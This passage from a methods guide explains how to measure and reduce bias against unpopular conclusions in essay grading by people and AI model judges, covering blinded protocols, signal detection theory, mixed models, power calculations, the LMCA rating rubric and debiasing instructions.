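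### A protocol for a department or laboratory

The best way to prevent leaks is to give two opposing essays the same first half, so that a grader who reads it can't tell which essay it came from. For example, both could begin by defending the claim that if people sometimes deserve blame, they have free will. One would then conclude that people have free will, and the other that nobody ever deserves blame.

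The following plan uses 24 graders and 12 topics. If an essay takes 20 minutes to mark, each grader needs four hours.

1. **Write the essays.** For each topic, write one first half and two second halves, matched in quality and length, that lead to a popular and an unpopular conclusion. This gives 24 essays.
2. **Make two versions of each.** The full version opens with a sentence that states the conclusion, such as "This essay argues that nobody ever deserves blame." The blinded version opens with a sentence of similar length that gives only the topic.
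3. **Write down the analysis in advance.** State which marks will count as the main result and how large a difference would matter.
4. **Assign the graders at random.** Twelve get full versions and 12 get blinded ones. Each marks one essay on every topic, six with popular conclusions and six with unpopular ones, in random order. Balance the assignments so that six graders mark each version of each essay. Graders should not discuss the essays or learn about the other version until the end.
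5. **Collect the first marks.** Give both groups only the opening sentence and first half. They mark clarity, accuracy about other philosophers and how well the essay defends its claims.
6. **Check what the graders know.** Ask the blinded group to guess the conclusion and say how confident they are. Ask the other group to state the conclusion, to make sure they noticed it.
7. **Hand out the second half.** Both groups now mark validity, the truth of the premises and the replies to objections. They can suggest changes to their earlier marks, with reasons, but the original marks stay on record.
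8. **Compare the groups.** Calculate the gap between essays with popular and unpopular conclusions in each group, starting with the first marks.

The two essays on each topic have the same first half, so quality cannot explain a gap in the first marks in the group with full versions. A gap in clarity or accuracy larger than chance would explain would be good evidence of a conclusion penalty. A gap in how well the essay defends its claims would be weaker evidence, since a grader may reasonably expect more support for a claim that leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe. The blinded group is a neutral comparison that helps show whether graders marked the unpopular essays down or the popular ones up. Some blinded graders will assume a conclusion anyway, and their guesses show which one.

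The later marks show whether blinding would help students. If the blinded graders are harsher than the other group on the second halves of essays with unpopular conclusions, they may be making up for deductions they could not make earlier, and the total marks could be just as unfair.

A laboratory can have one model mark all 48 versions, each in a new conversation, because nothing carries over between conversations. It should also use a new conversation for each stage and repeat the whole process perhaps ten times, since a model's marks can vary from run to run.

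A department using real student essays can still assign full and blinded versions at random, but an editor will have to remove the conclusion from each essay. The leak checks also become much more important. The editing may lower marks for clarity whatever the conclusion is, so the department should compare the change in marks between essays with popular and unpopular conclusions.

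## Calculating the penalty

Suppose graders give essays with unpopular conclusions an average of 62 out of 100 and essays with popular conclusions an average of 71. The nine-mark gap may be a penalty for the conclusion, but the essays with unpopular conclusions may also have been slightly worse. If they had been better, a penalty could have lowered their average to match the others, leaving no gap.

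### Comparing blinded and full marks

Marks from graders who don't know the conclusions show how the essays compare without a penalty. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Conclusion | Blinded text | Full text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| Popular | 71 | 71 | 0 |

The difference-in-differences estimate of the penalty is the change in marks from the blinded to the full text for unpopular conclusions, minus the same change for popular ones. Here that is −8 − 0 = −8, a penalty of 8 marks. The remaining mark of the nine-mark gap was there before graders could see the conclusions.

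Subtracting the change for popular conclusions removes anything that affects both kinds of essay equally. If deleting the conclusion made every blinded essay harder to follow and lowered its mark by three, the blinded averages would be 67 for popular conclusions and 68 for unpopular ones. The changes would be −5 and +3, so the estimate would still be 8. But if the deletion lowered marks by five for unpopular conclusions and three for popular ones, the estimate would fall to 6.

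Leaks also shrink the estimate. If 40 per cent of the blinded graders worked out the conclusions and marked as if they had seen them, the blinded average for unpopular essays would be 66.8 instead of 70, and the estimate would be 4.8. Dividing 4.8 by 0.6, the share of blinded graders who did not know the conclusions, recovers the 8 marks, but only if the tester has estimated that share accurately.

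The estimate doesn't show whether graders marked unpopular essays down or popular ones up. It would also be 8 if the unpopular essays fell from 70 to 66 and the popular ones rose from 71 to 75, so a tester should report both changes. The tester should also calculate the estimate separately for each criterion, since the conclusion may legitimately affect the scores on some of them.

When different people mark the full and blinded versions, as in the 24-grader protocol, the tester can first calculate the gap between each grader's marks for popular and unpopular essays. A harsh grader marks both kinds down, so the harshness cancels out. The penalty is the average gap among graders of the full versions minus the average gap among graders of the blinded ones, which in the example is 9 − 1 = 8.

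### Accept-or-reject judgments

Some tests only ask whether an argument is valid. The results are then percentages, and comparing differences between percentages can mislead because they cannot go below 0 or above 100. Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study memory and perception, offers another way to separate discrimination from response bias. It starts from two rates:

- The **hit rate** (*H*) is the share of valid arguments that the grader accepts.
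- The **false-alarm rate** (*F*) is the share of invalid arguments that the grader accepts.

The theory assumes that every argument gives the grader some impression of strength. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but impressions vary, so some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones. The grader accepts an argument if its apparent strength is above a threshold. Two numbers describe the grader:

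*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. The first number, *d′* ("d-prime"), measures discrimination as the distance between the average strengths of valid and invalid arguments. It is zero for a grader who cannot tell them apart. The second, *c*, the criterion, measures response bias. It is negative for a grader who accepts arguments readily and positive for a strict one.

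Applying the formulas to the average acceptance rates from the 1983 experiments gives these results:

| Conclusion | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 | −0.89 |
| Unbelievable | 0.56 | 0.10 | 1.43 | 0.57 |

The students were much more willing to accept believable conclusions. They also seem to have been worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they believed the conclusion, but psychologists dispute whether that difference is real.

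A tester can't use these formulas directly on a model judge that accepts every valid argument, because *z*(1) is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of arguments before calculating each rate.

### The dispute over response bias

For years, psychologists measured discrimination by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. In the 1983 averages, the result is 18 points for believable conclusions and 46 for unbelievable ones. In 2000, Klauer, Musch and Naumer criticised this method because it depends on assumptions that nobody had checked.

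Klauer and colleagues proposed a model in which a reader either detects whether an argument is valid or guesses. Belief could affect the chance of detection, the guess or both. If readers detect valid and invalid arguments equally often, the 1983 averages imply that students detected the status of 18 per cent of the arguments with believable conclusions and 46 per cent of those with unbelievable ones. When they guessed, they answered "valid" 87 per cent of the time for believable conclusions and 19 per cent for unbelievable ones. Klauer and colleagues' own experiments suggested that belief affects both detection and guessing.

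Dube, Rotello and Heit disagreed in 2010. They plotted the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as people became readier to accept arguments. The detect-or-guess model predicts a straight line, while signal detection theory predicts a curve. To get several points to plot, they asked people how confident they were in each verdict. One point includes only the arguments that people were very sure were valid, the next adds those they were fairly sure were valid, and so on.

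The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on the same curve. Dube and colleagues concluded that belief changes people's readiness to say "valid" without changing how well they reason. If so, theorists had spent almost 30 years trying to explain a difference in reasoning that did not exist.

Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, give figures from one of these experiments. People accepted 86 per cent of valid arguments and 61 per cent of invalid ones when the conclusion was believable, compared with 68 and 32 per cent when it was not. The full analysis found no effect of belief on how well people discriminated between valid and invalid arguments, although subtracting the acceptance rates suggests a clear one, with gaps of 25 points for believable conclusions and 36 for unbelievable ones. The values of *d′* are closer, at about 0.80 and 0.94.

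Rotello and Heit also criticise comparing accuracy between problems where logic and belief agree and problems where they conflict. The difference between those two accuracies always equals the difference in how often people accept believable and unbelievable conclusions, so it doesn't measure how well they reason. They illustrate this with an experiment that used abstract problems, half of them valid. The researchers told one group that 85 per cent were valid and another that 15 per cent were. When Rotello and Heit treated the first group's problems as "believable" and the second group's as "unbelievable", accuracy was 74 per cent where logic and "belief" agreed and 44 per cent where they conflicted, although the problems had no believable content.

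Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that the points lie on a straight line when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they did in most of the older experiments. In their reanalysis, the detect-or-guess model fitted the old data significantly better than the signal detection model did, and Dube and colleagues' data slightly better. They concluded that belief bias is more than response bias. Dube and colleagues defended their view the same year.

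Later experiments supported both sides. Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that belief affected discrimination on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. The effect also depended on cognitive ability and time to answer, appearing in abler people who had unlimited time. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) removed response bias by asking people which of two syllogisms was valid, since a general readiness to say "valid" cannot help anyone choose between them. Its first two experiments found no belief bias.

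*Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019) supports Dube and colleagues. People might find it hard to change their threshold from one argument to the next, so the researchers also compared groups who each saw only one kind of conclusion.

The largest analysis, *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, combined 22 data sets from 993 people. It estimated discrimination, on a scale like that of *d′*, at 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones. Given the data, a difference within 0.01 of zero was about seven times as probable as before. But each estimate had a margin of error of about 0.16, so belief could still have a modest effect on discrimination.

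The analysis also shows how pooling people's answers can distort *d′*. For example, two people could both have a *d′* of 1 even if one is strict, accepting 31 per cent of valid arguments and 7 per cent of invalid ones, and the other is lenient, accepting 84 and 50 per cent. Their pooled rates would be about 57 and 28 per cent, which give a *d′* of only 0.76. If the 1983 students' readiness to accept conclusions varied more for believable ones than for unbelievable ones, pooling could have created some of the difference between 0.67 and 1.43.

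An average can also hide opposite effects in different people. In one of the 22 sets, 182 people had taken a short test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The 111 who solved at least one puzzle had a *d′* of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. For the 71 who solved none, the figures were 0.49 and 0.55. Philosophy graders are probably more like the first group, although nobody has tested them.

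Philosophical arguments might also need a different measure. *Modeling causal conditional reasoning data using SDT* studied arguments with an "if" premise and, like Dube and colleagues' work on syllogisms, found that belief did not affect discrimination. But this time the points lay on a straight line. If that result holds generally, *d′* is the wrong measure for such arguments, and simple subtraction may be better. However, the analysis combined several kinds of inference, and mixing easy and hard problems can change the shape of the plot. Testers who use "if" arguments should calculate both measures and be cautious if the results differ.

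### What the dispute means for a grader

If belief changes only response bias, a grader who rejects a conclusion demands more of every argument for it but can still tell better arguments from worse ones. A department could trust such a grader to rank essays that defend the same conclusion, but not essays that defend different ones. The effect on students could still be large. For a grader with a *d′* of 1, moving the criterion from −0.5 to 0.5 cuts the share of valid arguments they accept from 84 to 50 per cent.

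If graders are better at telling strong arguments from weak ones when they disbelieve the conclusion, as the successful puzzle-solvers were, they are probably missing faults in essays they agree with. The department would then need to check essays with popular conclusions more carefully. Adding a few marks to every essay with an unpopular conclusion would still leave weak essays on the popular side with marks they had not earned.

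Graders might instead be worse at telling good essays from bad ones when they disbelieve the conclusion, for example by giving every such essay a middling mark without reading it closely. Good essays would then lose more marks than bad ones, and a fixed correction would be unfair to the best students.

### A model for graded marks

Essay marks differ because some graders are harsher, some essays are better, and graders disagree about the conclusions. A mixed model estimates all these influences together. It is a regression that also allows for differences between the particular graders and essays in the test:

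mark = *m* + grader + item + *q* × quality − *u* × unpopular − *d* × disbelief + error

- ***m*** is the starting point, the mark the model predicts when all the other terms are zero.
- **Grader** is how far a grader's marks tend to be above or below average. It measures severity.
- **Item** is how far an essay's marks are above or below what the other terms predict, perhaps because it is unusually well written. Without this term, the model would treat 24 low marks for one dull essay as 24 separate signs that graders dislike its conclusion.
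- **Quality** is a rating from a separate panel, or simply 1 for a clean essay and 0 for one with a planted flaw. The number *q* is how many marks each unit of quality earns.
- **Unpopular** is 1 if most of the named group rejects the conclusion and 0 otherwise. The number *u* is how many marks an essay loses for this, whatever the grader believes.
- **Disbelief** is 1 minus the grader's own credence in the conclusion. The number *d* is how many marks an essay would lose if the grader were certain that its conclusion was false.
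- **Error** is whatever remains, such as a grader's mood that afternoon.

An invented example shows how the model separates severity, disagreement and unpopularity. Three graders mark two equally good essays, one arguing that God exists and the other that God does not. Theism is the unpopular view. A grader of average severity who deducted nothing for the conclusion would give each essay 72. Graders deduct 2 marks if the conclusion is unpopular (*u* = 2) and 10 if they completely disbelieve it (*d* = 10).

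| Grader | Severity | Credence in God | Mark for theism | Mark for atheism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Average | 0.9 | 69 | 63 |
| Ben | Average | 0.1 | 61 | 71 |
| Cleo | 3 marks harsher | 0.9 | 66 | 60 |

Ana and Cleo have the same beliefs, but Cleo is more severe and gives both essays three fewer marks than Ana does. Ben is as severe as Ana, but he gives the theist essay eight fewer marks than she does because he disagrees with it. Averaging Ana's and Ben's marks cancels the effect of their disagreement and leaves 65 for the theist essay and 67 for the atheist one. The two-mark gap is due to theism's unpopularity.

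If every grader were like Ben, the gap would be ten marks, and no calculation could show how much of it came from the graders' disbelief and how much from the conclusion's unpopularity. The test therefore needs some graders who hold minority views. It also helps if all the graders mark a few of the same essays, so that the model can compare their severity directly.

In the model as written, the estimated effect of unpopularity would include any unmeasured difference in quality between popular and unpopular essays. To prevent this, a tester with blinded marks can add a term for the version (blinded or full) and let *u* and *d* differ between versions. The increases in *u* and *d* from the blinded to the full version then split the difference-in-differences estimate into parts due to unpopularity and disbelief.

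Letting *u* and *d* vary between graders shows whether all graders deduct a little or a few deduct a lot. Adding a term for quality multiplied by unpopularity shows whether good essays lose more marks than bad ones, which is the earlier question about discrimination.

For accept-or-reject judgments, the tester can use probit regression, which adds up the same terms and uses the bell curve to convert the total into a probability of acceptance. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* recommends this method, with terms for people and for arguments, because it is equivalent to the simple version of signal detection theory used here and doesn't require confidence ratings. The simple version fitted poorly in a study where people got nearly everything right, and the best model judges also get nearly all syllogisms right.

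The same analysis shows why the term for people matters. When the researchers left out differences between people and between arguments, their estimates of discrimination fell from 0.62 and 0.67 to 0.46 and 0.47.

### How many arguments a test needs

Suppose a grader or model marks matched pairs out of 10, and the tester subtracts the unpopular argument's mark from the popular one's in each pair. The number of pairs needed depends on how much these differences vary and on the smallest penalty worth detecting:

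pairs = [(1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation ÷ penalty]²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance level. The 0.84 gives 80 per cent power, meaning the test would detect a real penalty of that size four times out of five. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 mark, detecting a penalty of 0.3 marks takes about 88 pairs. Detecting a penalty half that size takes four times as many, about 350.

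The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs marked by the same grader usually aren't, because a grader who is unfair to one unpopular essay is likely to be unfair to others. If each grader marks twelve pairs and the correlation between one grader's paired differences is 0.1, the test needs about 2.1 times as many pairs, or 185 instead of 88. Pairs on the same topic are not independent either.

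Comparing blinded and full versions takes more marking, because both gaps are uncertain. If different graders mark the two versions, each group needs about 175 independent pairs to detect a difference of 0.3 marks, assuming the same standard deviation of 1.

The 24-grader protocol is small by this standard. Suppose marks out of 100 still vary with a standard deviation of 8 after allowing for the grader and the essay. If the penalty were the same for every grader and topic, the protocol would have 80 per cent power to detect a penalty of about 5.5 marks. That is enough to find a serious problem, but a department that cares about a two-mark penalty would need several times as many graders. It would also need more topics if the penalty varies from topic to topic.

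*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports a similar limit in an experiment on reducing other biases in model judges, such as a preference for formatted text. With 400 pairs of answers, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of at least 4 to 5 percentage points in agreement with human preferences. Two of the five models had smaller improvements that were not statistically significant, but this does not show that they failed to improve.

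### Repeated runs of one model

A laboratory can have a model mark the same pair a hundred times for very little money. This averages out random variation between runs but not differences between pairs. If the model marks down a phrase that happens to appear in one unpopular argument, it may do so in every run.

Suppose the standard deviation of 1 mark combines a standard deviation of 0.8 between pairs and one of 0.6 between runs (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). With 88 pairs marked once each, the standard error of the average penalty is about 0.11 marks. With 20 pairs marked 100 times each, it is about 0.18, even though the model has done more than 20 times as much marking. Someone who treated those 2,000 results as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.02 and could easily report a penalty that was only due to which 20 pairs were used.

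A few runs per pair are still worthwhile, since ten runs of each of the 88 pairs would reduce the standard error from 0.11 to 0.09. But all the runs come from one model, so they cannot show how a different model, or the next version of this one, would mark.

### Showing that a penalty is too small to matter

A department that wants to show its graders are fair can use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a penalty large enough to matter. Finding no significant penalty is not enough, because a small study could easily miss one.

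Before seeing any marks, the tester sets a limit, which is the smallest average penalty that would matter. The limit should depend on how the marks are used, including how many students a given penalty would move across a grade boundary. The tester then calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for the average penalty. If the whole interval lies between minus the limit and plus the limit, the test supports the claim that there is no important average penalty in either direction. When the true penalty is at or beyond the limit, the risk of wrongly making that claim is at most 5 per cent.

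Suppose the limit is 0.3 marks, and the average penalty in 88 independent pairs is 0.05 with a standard deviation of 1. The interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.23, so the department can rule out an important average penalty. With the same average and standard deviation from only 20 pairs, the interval would run from about −0.34 to 0.44. The penalty would not be significant, but the department could not conclude that the grading was fair, because the interval includes penalties above 0.3.

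If the true penalty is zero, a test with this limit needs about 96 pairs to have 80 per cent power. If the true penalty is 0.1 marks, which the department has decided is too small to matter, the test needs about 155 pairs, because the estimate will tend to be closer to the limit.

An average close to zero can also hide unfairness to individual students. Ana gave the atheist essay six marks fewer than the theist one, and Ben gave it ten more. In a department with equal numbers of graders like them, the average penalty for theism would be only two marks, and it could pass an equivalence test with a limit of three. But a student's mark would depend heavily on which kind of grader read the essay. The department should therefore also set a limit for *d*, the number of marks an essay loses when its grader disbelieves the conclusion, and test whether the data rule out anything larger.

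## Rubrics, instructions and training that reduce the penalty

Most remedies a department might try come from research on topics other than philosophy, such as syllogisms, opinions about social issues or racial bias in schools. The closest work is by Cooper and colleagues, who rated philosophical arguments with a detailed rubric. Their work gives some reason to think that people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree about the argument for it.

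### A rubric for philosophical arguments

The dataset is now called LMCA, short for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that it has grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, which are arguments against those positions. Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1. Four of them matter most for belief bias:

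- **Centrality** is how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength** is how far the critique refutes those claims. A strength of 0.5 means that a reader who accepted them should become half as confident.
- **Correctness** is the share of the critique that is true.
- **Clarity** is how well a reader who makes some effort can pin down what the critique means. A dense but rigorous proof can score 1.

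The others cover irrelevant material in the critique, its focus on a single issue, and its overall quality. Centrality multiplied by strength gives how much the critique refutes the whole position.

In one position in the dataset, the author argues for approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, because it lets voters be honest without thinking strategically. A critique gives the counterexample of Alice, who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. Her most honest vote would be for both A and B. But if she is confident that C will lose and fears that B might beat A, she should vote only for A, so she does have to think strategically. Four people rated this critique.

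| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Centrality × strength | Correctness | Clarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Fourth | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The strength scores range from 0.55 to 0.94, but the overall scores differ by only 0.08. This can happen when one rater sees the critique as a strong attack on a minor claim and another sees it as a weaker attack on a more important one. So a department that finds a penalty on one criterion should check whether it also appears in the combined mark.

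Some of the rules prevent raters from rewarding popularity. If a position defends dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, the critique "most philosophers think dualism is false" gets a strength of zero unless it also gives a reason to reject dualism. A critique that only asserts the opposite of the position also scores low. Raters also have to imagine that they initially found the position compelling, then judge how far the critique should move them. Since everyone imagines the same starting point, the score should depend less on what each rater believed beforehand.

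The rules are less effective against disbelief. When raters cannot check a statement, they score its correctness by how probable they think it is, so a rater who rejects an unpopular premise will give it a lower score than one who accepts it. Doubting a premise is legitimate, but the same doubt can lower the overall score twice, because raters start from centrality times strength, which the doubt may already have reduced, and then adjust for errors.

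### How far the raters agreed

Cooper and colleagues tested the ratings on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23. They worked alone at first, then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their disagreements. They were told to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument, never just because others disagreed.

The researchers measured how far each person's scores were from the group's final average, with half the weight on the overall score. The typical distance was 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion, depending on the rater, and 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. Part of this fall is automatic, because everyone's final scores contribute to the final average.

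The discussion reduced most large disagreements to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters agreed closely on the strength of a critique even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct. A fair grader has to do this, but it was a single critique, and discussion helped the raters agree. Most graders don't have that help.

Three disagreements remained large. One was over a critique of the position that poverty does not make people less free because only other people's actions can. In the critique's example, one person is born without legs and another has their legs removed by the government at birth. According to the critique, it is odd to call only the second person unfree, since both live with the same constraint. Three raters gave this critique a strength of 0.70 or more, and the fourth gave it 0.30. The critique depends on an intuition, and Cooper and colleagues admit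 that the intuitions people find compelling are often closely related to the conclusions they accept. Many philosophical arguments depend on intuitions, so this seriously limits what a rubric can do.

In other cases, raters had to judge the conclusion itself. If a position depends entirely on the claim that God exists, and a critique merely denies it, the raters' own opinions of that claim affect the scores for strength and correctness. Cooper and colleagues found that this caused much less disagreement than differing interpretations of the texts, though they accept that other raters might have given different results.

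Raters also disagreed about how much background knowledge to use. One position holds that selecting a deaf child through IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique of this position appeals to the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find that view intuitive, but philosophers have objected to it, and the raters had to decide whether to count objections the critique never mentions. An unpopular view may have more published objections than a popular one, so a grader who counts them all could penalise the unpopular view without noticing. A department should decide in advance which objections a student must answer.

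The number of raters is another limit. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and there are only 2,140 ratings, so more than half of the critiques have just one. The method is also slow, since rating one critique takes several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*.

Cooper rechecked most of her own scores before the discussion, with ratings from models available for comparison. Her average distance from the final scores fell from 0.123 to 0.077, and most of the improvement seemed to come from rechecking rather than from the models' ratings. Rechecking is an easy way to remove careless errors, but it may do little about belief bias, because a grader who rejects a conclusion will probably still reject it on a second reading.

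### Models that match the raters

According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. Because human ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would probably score about 85.

LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research produced with the AI company Anthropic. Multiple-choice questions on decision theory and a test of consistency make up 20 per cent each. On 10 August 2026 the highest-scoring model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with 73.6 ± 2.1 on the full index. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91. The best models were also well below the ceiling on LMCA alone, though the researchers loosely predict that models will start to reach that ceiling in about a year.

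The consistency test includes questions such as whether a model ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A. It suggests a check that needs no expert ratings. In a valid argument, doubt about the conclusion cannot consistently exceed the total doubt about the premises. A department could ask a model judge separately for the probability of each premise and of the conclusion. If the judge finds both premises of a valid argument almost certain and the conclusion almost impossible, its probabilities are inconsistent. Passing the check would not prove the judge fair, since a consistent judge can still unfairly take marks off for clarity.

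Older models made some large errors. Three human raters gave 0.05 or less to the bad criticism of the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The model, like the raters, judged that the argument failed, but it accepted a bad reason why. Cooper and colleagues found that showing models rated examples made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some errors of this kind.

Extra reasoning has helped less with ranking critiques than it did with syllogisms. In the 2025 tests, several models' "thinking" modes sometimes improved their rankings and sometimes made them worse, generally by small amounts. Every model already had instructions to think step by step, so the tests show only that reasoning beyond that added little.

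*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an experiment from August 2026, tried further training instead. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, on expert ratings to score each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing any reasoning. They tested it on critiques it had not seen and measured how often it put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs the experts had rated further apart.

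Training removed about half the gap between Qwen and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement held when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not simply memorised phrases. In a follow-up on one of the five data splits, longer training using only 262 critiques cut the error from 0.111 to 0.053.

Most of the gain came from bad critiques. Before training, Qwen gave scores of 0.9 or more to 29 per cent of the very weak critiques written by models and 10 per cent of those written by people. After training, it scored none of them that high. This training would help a department whose model judge is too generous. The result is weaker evidence about the opposite error, marking down a good argument because the judge rejects its conclusion.

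### What agreement with experts cannot show

A model that agrees with experts may have learned their biases. Suppose two arguments both deserve 0.8, but the experts give 0.6 to the one with an unpopular conclusion. A model that copies these ratings will match the experts perfectly, while a fair model that gives both arguments 0.8 will seem to have made a mistake. The risk is greater with LMCA because one person supplied most of the ratings.

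Even if the experts were fair, the measure in the training experiment would miss a conclusion penalty, because it compares critiques of the same position, nearly all of which conclude that the position is wrong. A judge could take 0.2 off the score of every critique of a popular position and still rank them correctly.

Correlation does compare critiques of different positions, but it is not very sensitive to a penalty on some of them. Suppose fair ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, and an otherwise perfect judge takes 0.1 off half of the critiques, whatever their quality. Its correlation with the fair ratings would still be about 0.986, or about 0.95 if the penalty were 0.2. A department therefore needs matched pairs to test a model judge, even if the judge does well on LMCA. If it trains its own judge, it should collect ratings from both supporters and opponents of each conclusion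 and give the two sides equal weight.

### Instructions to people

Telling people to reason logically is the simplest remedy, and psychologists have tried it many times. *Debiasing by instruction* (Evans, Newstead and colleagues, 1994) reports three experiments with syllogisms. An earlier study had reduced belief bias by stressing that a conclusion must necessarily follow from the premises. Belief bias persisted in the first two experiments, even though one of them copied the earlier instructions exactly. In the third, more elaborate instructions that did not mention logical necessity reduced it by a statistically significant amount, though that may still be too little to matter to a student. The researchers concluded that instructions can reduce belief bias but not eliminate it.

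Even this modest success is disputed. Crane (2015), in *Debiasing Reasoning*, describes a replication by Heit and Rotello, who found that the instructions changed people's response bias but not their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. The instructions could still be useful to a department if they make graders equally strict about believable and unbelievable conclusions, because that would remove the penalty. If they only make graders stricter about everything, students with unpopular views are no better off relative to the others.

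Other kinds of instruction have a mixed record. *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias* notes that earlier attempts often failed, and that the successes did not replicate. Its own experiment reworded the task to make the question clearer, and people became much more accurate. Graders could misunderstand a criterion in the same way. A grader who sees "convincing" may mark whether the argument convinced them, whereas "how well do the premises support the conclusion?" is harder to misread.

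Crane also reviews research suggesting that paying people for correct answers does little to reduce errors of this type. A 2013 study by Ball found that practice and feedback both improved performance on syllogisms, though it did not separate better reasoning from changes in response bias. Feedback requires a right answer, so in philosophy it would work best on arguments with deliberately planted flaws.

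Asking graders for written reasons may help, but only if the mark depends on them. *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes* describes two studies in which people learned about the law of large numbers, the principle that bigger samples give more reliable averages, and then judged everyday arguments. Belief bias disappeared when they had to justify their view of an argument's strength in writing, but remained when they used a rating scale.

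Model judges have acknowledged that a claim had no evidence and still given it a high score. A grader could make the opposite error by writing fair comments on an essay with an unpopular conclusion but giving it too low a mark. To prevent this, a department could have graders list an essay's faults and deduct a fixed number of marks for each type. But people find more faults in arguments they reject, so graders would also have to search every essay equally hard.

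### Considering the opposite

Charles Lord and Mark Lepper, who helped run the 1979 study of opinions about the death penalty, later tested a way to reduce the bias it found. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that people are biased because they fail to think about possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. One experiment examined how people judge new evidence on social issues, and the other examined how they test their impressions of someone's personality. According to Crane, prompting people to consider the opposite worked better than telling them to be unbiased. The two experiments had only about 150 participants in total, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

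For a grader, considering the opposite could mean asking, "Would I have given this paragraph the same mark if it had supported the other side?" This is easiest to answer when both sides could use the same kind of reasoning. A grader who marks down an essay against free will for relying on an intuition can check whether they would do the same to an essay defending free will. The question is harder to answer when the argument has no counterpart on the other side, as with the step-by-step argument for the Repugnant Conclusion.

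The evidence from reasoning tasks is less consistent. Crane cites a 2007 study by Macpherson and Stanovich in which people did somewhat better after being told about a bias and advised to consider the opposite. But in the 1994 research on syllogisms, advice to test several hypotheses had little effect. Marking an essay is probably more like judging evidence on a social issue than judging a syllogism, which is a reason to give more weight to the 1984 experiment on social issues.

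### Specific criteria

The best evidence that rubrics can reduce bias comes from research on race. In Education Next, David Quinn describes how teachers judged a second-grader's story about his weekend. The name of the boy's brother suggested that the writer was either Black or white. The teachers first used a vague seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level". About 35 per cent placed the story at grade level or above when the writer seemed white, compared with 30 per cent when he seemed Black. The same teachers then used a four-point rubric about how well the writer recounted an event. About 37 per cent put the story in the top two categories, whether the writer seemed Black or white.

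The rubric always came second and had fewer points on its scale, and Quinn says the difference in scales might have affected the result. The teachers judged only one short story and had no deadline. Quinn also mentions earlier research in which rubrics did not make grading more reliable unless teachers were trained to use them.

The experiment doesn't show that a rubric would reduce a conclusion penalty. A brother's name is irrelevant to how well a child tells a story, but an essay's conclusion is part of its argument and can be a legitimate reason to doubt its premises. It is also easier to check whether a child has recounted an event than whether a student has answered an objection well. A department could split the judgment about objections into smaller questions, such as whether the essay states the objection accurately and whether the reply addresses it. Graders could still mark an essay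 down for its conclusion under a vague criterion such as "overall persuasiveness".

Comparing essays side by side is another way to avoid a vague scale. The first two experiments in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* found no belief bias when people compared syllogisms this way, but Crane reports that belief did affect accuracy in later versions of the task. Graders could use this method to rank essays that defend the same conclusion, since dislike of the conclusion would affect all of them. They would still need another way to compare the best essay for an unpopular view with the best essay for a popular one.

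### Panels of graders who disagree

Averaging the marks of a supporter and an opponent cancels their biases if the biases are equal and opposite, as it does for the raters who check matched pairs. Suppose opponents of the death penalty give essays defending it eight marks fewer than equally good essays against it, and supporters do the reverse. A panel with one grader from each side would then give equally good essays the same average mark, whichever position they defend.

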